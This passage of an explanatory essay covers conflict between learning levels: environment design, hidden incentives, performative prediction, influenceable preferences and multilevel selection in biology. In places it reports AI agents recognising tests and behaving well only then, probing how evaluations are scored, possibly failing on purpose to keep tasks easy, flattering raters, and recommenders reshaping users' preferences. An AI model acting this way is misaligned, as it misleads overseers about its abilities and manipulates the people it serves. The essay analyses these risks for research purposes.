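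Developers also lose some control over what an agent knows. They sometimes leave dangerous information out of a model's training data, but an agent that learns in use may find the same information later, one harmless-looking piece at a time.

Some of these problems affect fixed models too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that memory settings and instructions can change what a fixed model does across sessions. It recommends testing whole interaction histories, varying the order in which a user discloses information, the breaks between sessions and the changes of topic. A tester could then see whether an assistant becomes steadily more certain about an unsettled question. Simulated users are useful for this, but they cannot show how the exchange affects real people.

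The Oxford Martin article proposes measuring how far an agent has moved from the version that passed its tests, and testing it again when the change exceeds a limit. The choice of measure matters. If one request in 1,000 asks for malware and the agent goes from refusing all such requests to refusing half, its behaviour has changed on only 0.05% of requests. A limit of 1% on changed answers would not trigger a new test, so developers would need separate limits for rare but dangerous requests.

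The article also suggests logs of what the agent learns, separate components for safety and for new learning, and continuous certification instead of a single approval. It expresses hope that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but says the tools for this don't yet exist.

If an agent learns from its tests, testing it more often may teach it to recognise them and behave more carefully only then. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and discarding it afterwards, so that the agent in use learns nothing from the test. Agents may also aim for a good test score. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

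## What happens when the environment adapts too?

An agent that works out how its testers score it is adapting to its environment, and the environment may also be adapting to the agent. Developers may build the environment to adapt, like the research assistant's task generator. The agent may change its environment on purpose, for example by persuading a council to publish its traffic counts in a searchable form. Or the environment may change as a side effect of the agent's success, as when users who trust the assistant stop checking its sources.

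### Tasks chosen for regret

Unsupervised environment design automates the choice of training tasks. Developers supply an environment with some features left open, such as the wall positions in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the agent's current abilities. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of doing this. Random walls seldom form anything like a maze. A generator rewarded for making the agent fail can wall in the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. The paper's own method, PAIRED, rewards the generator for regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the agent's actual score.

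Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The antagonist and the agent in training, called the protagonist, each try the same maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The generator and the antagonist both receive this amount as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

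Suppose that an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.01 for every step it took, and 0 for failing. The generator could propose any of four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path with one corner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In this round, the generator earns 0.7 by proposing the path with one corner, so training makes it more likely to build corners. The protagonist loses 0.7, which pushes it to learn to turn them. Once it does this as well as the antagonist, the regret for that maze falls to 0 and the labyrinth earns the generator the most reward. The tasks therefore get harder as the protagonist improves. Because agents earn more for solving a task quickly, the generator earns the most by proposing the easiest task that the antagonist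 can solve and the protagonist can't.

### What the generator's objective teaches

Regret pushes the protagonist to succeed wherever success is possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist together do as well as they can against the protagonist. If outcomes also divide clearly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds on every solvable task, the protagonist's policy will too.

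The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches this equilibrium. Learners with opposed rewards, like the writing subagent and its checker, can cycle without settling. The estimate of regret also depends on the antagonist's skill. If a maze is solvable but neither agent solves it, its estimated regret is 0 and the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

PAIRED helped in practice. In hand-designed mazes that no agent had trained on, its agents solved one labyrinth in 40% of trials and another maze in 18%. Agents whose generator was trained only to make them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

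Choosing tasks by regret may also prevent some wrong goals, such as running to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in one corner, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses so little average score that training may accept it, as with the coin. But a generator that maximises regret can propose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where this mouse does badly. The researchers prove that nearly minimising the worst-case regret rules out this failure, while nearly maximising the average score does not.

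In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random mazes, but they still sometimes produced mice with the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that the generator can produce the revealing mazes and that the reward is correct there. If the developers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching corners, the generator would have trained it to seek corners very reliably.

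### Later ways of choosing tasks

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reports that PAIRED proved hard to train. Many later methods have no learned generator. They may score random tasks and replay the useful ones, or make small changes to tasks that worked before. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the tasks and the agent's policy still change at the same time under these methods, so the agent faces non-stationarity even without another learner in its environment.

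Researchers have also looked for a better score than regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explains that regret can stay high on a task even after the agent has learned all it can from it. For example, a maze may have two identical doors, one of them locked. Someone who knew which one was locked would always succeed, but the agent can only guess, so its regret never falls to 0.

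A popular alternative is learnability, p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. *No Regrets* (2024) chooses tasks directly by learnability and reports better training on its test problems. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score, citing evidence that the usual estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. But learnability doesn't solve the two-door problem, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score.

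A generator can also use more information about the agent. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give it a summary of the agent's current policy, and add synthetic data so that it needs fewer trials with the agent itself. For language models, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that write tasks with uncertain outcomes or shift training between types of problem. (Absolute Zero puts the generator and the learner in one model.)

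An agent might in turn learn about its generator. In a March 2026 account, one researcher reports that agents trained with five methods of environment design learned to predict features of the next environment, its difficulty and how far it would differ from the last. This is weak evidence because the account summarises work in progress. An agent that can make such predictions might be able to steer its own training, for instance by failing on purpose so that its tasks stay easy, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. PAIRED rewards the protagonist only for its score in the current maze, so the protagonist has no reason to influence later mazes unless some other part of the training process gives it one.

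### Agents that change their surroundings on purpose

Most theories of reinforcement learning let an agent move around in its world but not change how the world works. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Change the World*, a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, add actions that do. One of their examples is a robot that has to cross a fast river. It can look for the best way to wade, or it can put stepping stones in the water first. The theory divides the robot's decisions into two layers:

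| | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The robot's position | The state of the river, including any stones |
| Actions | Moving | Placing stones |
| When it acts | At every step | Before each crossing |
| Reward | What the robot earns by crossing | The expected value of the next crossing, minus the cost of the change |

The lower layer has a transition kernel, a table that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. The upper layer treats this whole table as its situation, and its actions replace the table with another. Unlike a manager in a hierarchy, the upper layer doesn't set subgoals.

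Suppose crossing a river has an average value of 4 without a stone and 9 with one. Trying to place a stone subtracts 2 from the total, and there is a 50% chance that the current washes the stone away immediately. If an agent tries once and then crosses once, the expected value is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, only slightly better than 4. For ten crossings, the expected total is 65 − 2 = 63 with the attempt and 40 without it, assuming that a stone that isn't washed away immediately stays in place. An agent can therefore gain more from altering its environment when it expects to use that environment for longer.

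To find a good plan, the algorithm works out the best policy for every available version of the river, then uses the values of those policies to decide which changes are worth making. Errors in the lower layer can therefore mislead the upper one. Lu and colleagues prove that if the estimated transition probabilities are off by at most δ, the estimated value of a policy is off by at most

γ δ V_max / (1 − γ)

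where γ is the discount on later rewards and V_max is the highest possible value. With γ at 0.9 and V_max at 10, an error of 1% in the probabilities could change the estimated value by as much as 0.9.

In a made-up problem with three situations, the best changes to the environment raised the average value by 84%, while random changes sometimes did worse than leaving the environment alone. In a simulated market, the agent's lower layer traded an asset while its upper layer moved interest rates, which influenced whether the economy was in a boom, a recession or a stable period. Over 100 episodes, this agent earned more than either an agent that changed rates at random or one that traded in a randomly varying economy. The researchers also let agents alter the physics of a pole-balancing task and the slipperiness of a grid world. In these tests the designers had defined the possible changes in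 advance, so the results don't show that an agent could discover useful changes by itself.

Both layers serve the same reward, so conflict is more likely with others who share the environment than between the layers. In the simulated market, the agent sets interest rates to suit its own trades, and its objective doesn't include the effects on people with mortgages. A designer could add their losses to the penalty for a change, but would first have to know about them.

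### An outer loop that reveals an incentive

An agent can also change its environment without anyone intending it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess. Such a change is a problem when it raises the score in a way the designers didn't intend. But a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs isn't always bad. A good collision alarm changes the traffic data it learns from, because drivers who hear it avoid crashing.

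Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. They built two small tests to find out when a learner starts to act on one. In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the designers want an agent that ignores the future, so they set its learning rule to count only the present reward, and the agent passes the test if it defects.

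The other test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that average zero. Its best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected total squared error of 2. Always predicting just above 0.5 for one number reduces this to about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on that number and removes the error of 1 on the other.

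Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though neither the reward nor the inner learning rule had changed.

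Much of this happens because a fast learning loop runs inside a slower one. Suppose one learner in a population happens to cooperate repeatedly while the rest defect. At the end of an interval it earns 0 and the others earn −0.5, so the outer loop copies it. The inner loop pushes each learner towards defecting, but the outer loop selects learners that have benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

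Population-based training led to cooperation even when it selected after every step, so the time horizon isn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picked up a correlation between cooperating and getting a better reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward. In support of this, they found that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could fail without any outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

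Their remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. If only one learner cooperates, it gets −1 and its successor gets 0.5, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping brought both tests back to nearly normal results. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

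The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with larger changes only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive. The simulation shows that a developer can increase a system's influence on its users by adding a tuning procedure, even if nothing in the procedure refers to users. It doesn't show how much real readers change, because the researchers built the users' reactions into it.

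### Stable and optimal predictions

Even without an outer loop, a prediction can change what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two targets:

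- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that it causes itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- An optimal model has the lowest error after deployment of all possible models, when each is judged on the data that it would cause.

Suppose the bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If it predicted a 50% default rate for everybody, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. Raising the prediction for the riskier group by 10 points raises that group's default rate by 2 points, and lowering the prediction for the safer group reduces its rate by the same proportion. The bank starts by predicting 50% for the riskier group, observes 70% and retrains. As it keeps retraining, it observes 74%, then 74.8%, and the rate settles at 75%. The model is then stable, because the bank's prediction matches the default rate it observes.

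The optimal predicted default rate for the riskier group is about 83%, although only about 77% then default. The average squared error still falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the harsher prediction pushes default rates away from 50% and makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, without accounting for the additional borrowers who default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data change only mildly when the model changes. The proof also assumes that people finish reacting before the bank retrains, much as a worker adapts before its manager changes in two-timescale learning. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other.

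Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which the optimal prediction is ½ and no stable one exists. Something similar could happen with a traffic app. If drivers avoid a road whenever the app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, the road stays clear and the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is lower, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining would switch the forecast between 0% and 100% forever, although a constant forecast of 50% would have the smallest squared error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst possible one.

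Developers may still prefer stability, which they can check with the data they already have. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, notes that these data generally don't reveal how any other model would perform once deployed. The review compares the optimal model to the leader in a game who anticipates everyone else's response, like a government that sets a tax knowing how firms will react. To find the optimal model, a developer has to learn how people respond to predictions, and can also use that knowledge to steer them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that ordinary retraining is often enough to reach a stable model.

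### When people's preferences change

People are part of an agent's environment, and developers usually judge the agent by what people want. If the agent changes what people want, it also changes the standard it is judged by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by including the person's current "cognitive state" in every situation. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

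In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every further exposure at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, two exposures add up to 0 and three add up to 100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings over three steps or more will therefore convert him. Bob approves of this once he is a believer, though he would have been appalled beforehand.

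The result depends on the AI's planning horizon, though a shorter horizon isn't always safer. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may show him clickbait, which gets a click now and makes him distrust its recommendations later. A longer horizon lets the AI account for that distrust, but it also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase reward, as with the robot's stepping stones. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a long enough horizon favours the change whenever the average reward after it is higher than it could have been without it.

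They compare eight standards for deciding whose ratings should count:

| Standard | What judges the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards the AI for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Permits almost any influence, provided the person ends up approving |
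| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds, and can still favour influence |
| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
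| Myopic reward | Only the immediate reaction | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

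The weakness of initial reward is less obvious than the others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will change his preferences by encouraging him to become a poet, and will then keep him in that life however miserable he gets.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. In Bob's case, it rules out conspiracy theories because his original preferences rate them worse than nothing. It would allow an AI to teach him Spanish if every version of Bob approved. But if even one possible version of him objects to a change, the AI can't make it, however much the others would gain.

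Several current methods resemble the more permissive standards. Training recommenders on clicks is close to real-time reward. Training a language model on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Researchers have observed flattery in language models, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the standard caused it.

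The examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows how people's preferences change, and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. Better knowledge wouldn't solve the main problem, because the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. If Bob at first dislikes exercise and later loves it, an AI that pushes him through the first session looks like a good coach. The researchers conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious system or judge which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing preferences.

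*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It argues that ParetoUD shows caution alone makes alignment trivial, and that developers also need an account of how to evaluate changes in preferences. This seems right about ParetoUD, but it brings back the problem with privileged reward, because somebody has to decide which changes are good.

Some researchers influence people deliberately. Methods that learn from human comparisons assume a formula for how people compare two examples of behaviour, such as by the total reward in each. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to bring people's answers closer to the formula, instead of changing the formula to fit people. It treats the reward function behind those answers as separate from the answers, so the aim is to change how people express their preferences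 without changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues' model separates the two less clearly, because a cognitive state includes anything that affects a rating. If the research assistant's developers teach raters to mark down every missing caveat, some may come to want more caveats in what they read at home.

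## How have living things dealt with conflict between levels?

Animals consist of cells, cells contain genes, and some animals live in colonies, so living things are nested by composition. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and pass these differences on. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) explains that cells, organisms and colonies can all meet these conditions, and so can the DNA inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Multilevel selection, which is selection at two or more levels at once, can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another.

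### Losing in every group and winning overall

Suppose two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators and two defectors in the first, and two cooperators and eight defectors in the second. Cooperators give up some of their own reproduction to help everyone in their group. In a group where a fraction p of the members are cooperators, each defector leaves 1 + 5p offspring and each cooperator leaves 0.5 + 5p. Offspring behave like their parents.

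| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Total offspring | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Cooperators' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share after | 78% | 16% | 60% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups, because a defector always leaves half an offspring more than a cooperator in the same group. But their share of the whole population rises, because the group with more cooperators produces more than twice as many offspring as the other.

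The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates these two effects. Frank's *The Price Equation Program* (2018) gives this form for a population divided into groups:

change in the overall share = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here w is a group's relative fitness (its offspring per member divided by the population average), and Δp is the change in the cooperators' share of the group.

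- The first term is the covariance between a group's fitness and its share of cooperators. It measures selection between groups, and is positive if groups with more cooperators grow more.
- The second term is the average change in the cooperators' share within groups, with each group weighted by its fitness. It measures selection within groups.

In the example, the average member of the population leaves 3.25 offspring. The groups average 4.6 and 1.9, so their relative fitnesses are about 1.415 and 0.585. Each group's relative fitness differs from the average by 0.415 and its share of cooperators by 0.3, so the first term is 0.415 × 0.3, or about +0.125. The second term is (1.415 × −0.0174 + 0.585 × −0.0421)/2, or about −0.025. The two terms add up to +0.10, which is the rise in the share of cooperators from 50% to 60%.

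The cooperators' success depends on how the groups form. If the offspring settled in new groups that each had 60% cooperators, the first term would be zero, and the cooperators' share would fall to about 57% in the next generation. If the original ten cooperators had formed one group and the ten defectors the other, the cooperators' share would have risen from 50% to 85%. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cooperators that destroy themselves by helping. They could not persist when every group started with the same mix, but they could when groups were so small that most contained only one type. The two terms balanced at an average group size of about 1.5, which agreed with the researchers' experiments.

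Defection spreads within a group because selection depends on relative numbers. If a cooperator in the example switched to defecting, it would leave as many offspring as before. It would gain 0.5 offspring by no longer cooperating, but lose 0.5 because the cooperators' share of the group would fall by a tenth. The nine other members would also lose 0.5 each, so the defector would gain only relative to them.

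So selection doesn't generally make groups better at reproducing. In the evenly mixed groups, the average number of offspring falls from 3.7 to about 3.55 in one generation as defectors spread. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that groups will look designed to maximise their own fitness only if there is almost no selection within them, for example because all their members are clones.

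### Is group selection a separate force?

Kin selection explains the same change without comparing groups. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if br > c, where b is the benefit of help, c is the cost to the helper, and r is relatedness, or how strongly an individual's own type predicts the types around it. In the example, b is 5 and c is 0.5. The average cooperator is in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector is in one with 32%, so r is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 5 × 0.36 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is the difference between the cooperators' average of 3.9 offspring and the defectors' 2.6. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, concludes that the long dispute between supporters of kin selection and group selection was "largely over nothing".

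Some biologists consider the Price equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a definition of selection. Gardner's description fits the equation's use here, since the answer came from assumptions about offspring that the equation did not supply.

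Another objection is that the first term can be positive even when groups have no effect. Suppose one type always leaves two offspring and the other always leaves one, whatever group they are in. With the same starting mix, the equation still assigns +0.06 to selection between groups, because one group contains more of the type that leaves two offspring. A rival method, contextual analysis, counts only the effect of a group's character on its members' fitness, which here is zero. Gardner rejects contextual analysis as a theory of group selection because it treats the individual as the unit that selection acts on. The amount of "group selection" in a population therefore depends partly on how the term is defined.

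### Genes that bias their own transmission

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene can usually spread only by helping its carrier leave more offspring. This is close to a factored objective, in which a part gains only when the whole does.

Meiotic drivers are genes or stretches of DNA that break the rule. The first two examples below come from *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026), and the third comes from a preprint, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025).

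| Driver | Offspring that inherit it (50% would be fair) | Cost to its carriers | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ab10* in maize | About 70–83%, through the female line | Fewer seeds and less viable pollen in plants with two copies | About 6% of maize lines |
| *t*-haplotype in house mice | 90–100%, through males | Death or sterility in mice with two copies | From none to about 30% of a population |
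| *Segregation Distorter* in fruit flies | Up to 100%, through males | Lower male fertility, because it kills sperm | Under 10% in each population |

*Ab10* carries genes for motor proteins that pull it quickly towards the part of the dividing cell that will become the egg. The *t*-haplotype impairs the swimming of all of a male's sperm but partly protects those that carry it. *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm whose chromosome contains many repeats of a particular target sequence.

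A driver this strong might be expected to take over. To find out why *Segregation Distorter* has not, Chang and colleagues crossed flies that carried it with 90 strains from North Carolina. Only two strains appeared to lack a vulnerable target. In 74 of the other 88, the driver reached fewer than 90% of offspring, which the researchers took as evidence of suppressor genes. (The preprint's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90 strains.)

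One suppressor also roughly doubled fertility. Males with the driver averaged 225 offspring if they had this suppressor and 104 if they didn't. Suppressed males typically passed the driver to about 55% of their offspring, while unsuppressed males passed it to nearly all of them. The driver would therefore reach about 124 offspring with suppression and 104 without it. In these crosses, as with the defector in the example, the driver gained a larger share of the offspring but not a larger number. The experiment also shows why suppressors spread. A gene on another chromosome gets no benefit from the driver's unfair share, but it benefits when its carrier has twice as many offspring.

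A suppressor can even evolve from a driver. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* disables sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are female. Its suppressor is a modified copy of *Dox* that makes small RNAs, which silence the original. Researchers usually can't detect a suppressed driver until they cross the flies with a population that lacks the suppressor. Inheritance that looks fair may therefore hide an old conflict in which suppressors are still blocking a driver.

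### Cells that multiply at the body's expense

A cancer cell gains descendants within the body through mutations that help it survive, divide and take space and nutrients from other cells. The body loses healthy tissue and often dies. Laplane and colleagues report that in the United States in 2017–2019, 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men developed cancer before age 50. They argue that such early cases are common enough for natural selection to favour bodies that resist cancer.

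Bodies have several defences against damaged and mutant cells. The gene *TP53* can cause a damaged cell to kill itself. The lining of the intestine consists of small pits called crypts. A mutant stem cell may take over its own crypt but has no clear way to spread to the next. Most other cells in such tissues leave within days, along with their mutations. The immune system destroys some mutant cells.

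The life cycle adds two further protections. Most animals start life as a single cell, so their cells are nearly identical genetically and have little to gain by competing. In the Price equation, this removes most of the variation within the group, as when all the cooperators formed a group of their own. Many animals also have a separate germ line, the only cells that produce eggs or sperm, so a mutation in a liver cell can spread through the liver but cannot reach the next generation. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that many organisms thrive without either protection. Some flatworms, for example, reproduce by tearing themselves in two.

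Gardner concludes, as do Laplane and colleagues, that cancer is usually not multilevel selection in Price's strict sense, because most cancers die with their host and selection among cells has no lasting effect on the next generation of bodies. The body's defences can therefore improve over many generations, while nearly every cancer starts from scratch. Transmissible cancers are an exception. One spreads between Tasmanian devils through bites and can outlive any of its hosts.

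Success at a lower level doesn't always harm the whole. Mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* help cells to spread through the lining of the oesophagus, but may protect against cancer there. Conflict between a cell and its mitochondria can even hold back conflict between the cell and the body. Some mitochondrial DNA copies itself faster because it has lost sections, and this harms the cell. Cells in a rare benign kidney tumour are packed with mutant mitochondria, which seem to prevent the cells from becoming malignant.

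Insect colonies face a similar problem when workers reproduce for themselves. Honeybee workers attack nestmates that have developed ovaries and eat eggs laid by other workers, behavior that biologists call policing. Policing isn't universal. In one Japanese ant species without queens, Laplane and colleagues describe a lineage of large workers that lay many eggs and do little else. In *Formica* ants, more workers reproduce after a colony loses its queen.

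Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, extends the language of policing to the body, describing tumour suppressors, tissue structure and the immune system as ways to enforce a social contract among cells. But *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (2024) argues that one can describe the same mechanisms equally well as maintenance. A gene that repairs DNA would benefit the body even if damaged cells never multiplied. So the fact that a mechanism stops cancer doesn't show that it evolved to catch cheating cells.

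### Selection as Bayesian inference

Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, show that selection at several levels follows the same equations as a standard method of learning from data. Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the new probabilities, or posterior. To describe selection, one replaces the prior with each type's share of the population and the likelihood with its fitness. The two groups of ten then look like this:

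| Type | Share before (prior) | Offspring (likelihood) | Product | Share after (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, first group | 0.40 | 4.5 | 1.80 | 0.554 |
| Defector, first group | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.154 |
| Cooperator, second group | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.046 |
| Defector, second group | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.246 |

The products add up to 3.25, the average number of offspring. Dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The two rows for cooperators add up to 60%, as before. Offspring numbers above 1 are not probabilities, but only their ratios affect the result.

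Other researchers had already noticed the equivalence for a single level. Czégel and colleagues extend it to groups within groups, which correspond to Bayesian models with several layers of hidden variables. If cells can no longer reproduce independently, so that their fitness depends entirely on the body they belong to, the corresponding model loses its direct link between cells and data. The population's average fitness corresponds to the model's evidence, which measures how well the whole model predicts the data.

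They use this last correspondence to interpret major transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies. On their account, units combine into a larger unit if this raises their average fitness, just as a statistician prefers the model with more evidence. The algebra is exact, but the broader claim that evolution built complex organisms through learning mechanisms comparable to people's is a proposal. Their model does not explain how a group acquires heritable properties beyond its mix of members. It also does not cover groups that repeatedly form and dissolve, which they leave to later work.

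The comparison between selection and Bayesian inference is weaker when fitness depends on what others do. The likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't ordinarily depend on how many people believe it, but a cooperator's fitness in the example depends on how many other cooperators are in its group, so the "likelihoods" change with the "prior". As a result, selection in the evenly mixed groups lowered average fitness from 3.7 to 3.55, whereas repeated Bayesian updates on the same data never lower the average likelihood. Selection can therefore follow the same equation as learning without the population learning anything useful to it.

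### Evolution as multilevel learning

*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) also nests levels by speed, but makes a larger claim. It assumes that every evolving system has a loss function, a quantity that it reduces over time as a neural network reduces its error, and variables that change at clearly different speeds. For life, it requires at least three levels: a fast-changing environment, an organism's traits, and its genes, which change slowest. Slow levels absorb information from fast ones and pass back predictions.

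Vanchurin and colleagues describe conflict between levels as frustration, a term from physics for a state in which competing demands cannot all be met. Three neighbours who each want a different colour of house have this problem if only two colours of paint are available. Frustration can occur between a part and the whole, as when the best setting for one neuron is not the best for its network. It can also occur when one part belongs to several larger units that work on different timescales. They argue that evolution can balance such conflicts but never fully resolve them, and that the attempt produces new levels of organisation. One of their examples is programmed cell death, which harms the cell but benefits the organism.

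Little of this is proved. The paper postulates seven principles and argues that ten features of life, including parasites and natural selection, follow from them. But it started from the known features of life and worked back to the principles, so their agreement is weak evidence. The loss function is also a strong assumption. When a writing subagent and its checker adapt to each other in circles, no single quantity falls at every step, and the same could happen between a parasite and its host. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted something that ordinary evolutionary theory doesn't.

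*Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) models animals that learn. It uses an extended Price equation to combine natural selection with reinforcement learning, and adapts the model to populations whose members differ from one another.

### Do cells have goals?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, treats cells and tissues as agents with goals of their own. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he characterises an agent by the size of the largest goal it can pursue. A single cell keeps its own internal conditions stable. Cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals can together pursue a larger goal, such as the correct shape of a limb. On this view, a cancer cell has lost contact with the larger goal and treats the rest of the body as its environment, but is no more selfish than a healthy cell. This is compatible with the evolutionary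 account, but it suggests treating cancer by restoring communication between cells instead of killing the cancerous ones.

Levin bases his case partly on how tissues recover from disruption. In 2012, he, Vandenberg and Adams described tadpoles with badly misplaced facial features. Many of these features moved towards their normal positions as the animals grew. This resembles the test in which a researcher moves a rat's water, because the tissue reached its usual result despite starting from an unfamiliar arrangement.

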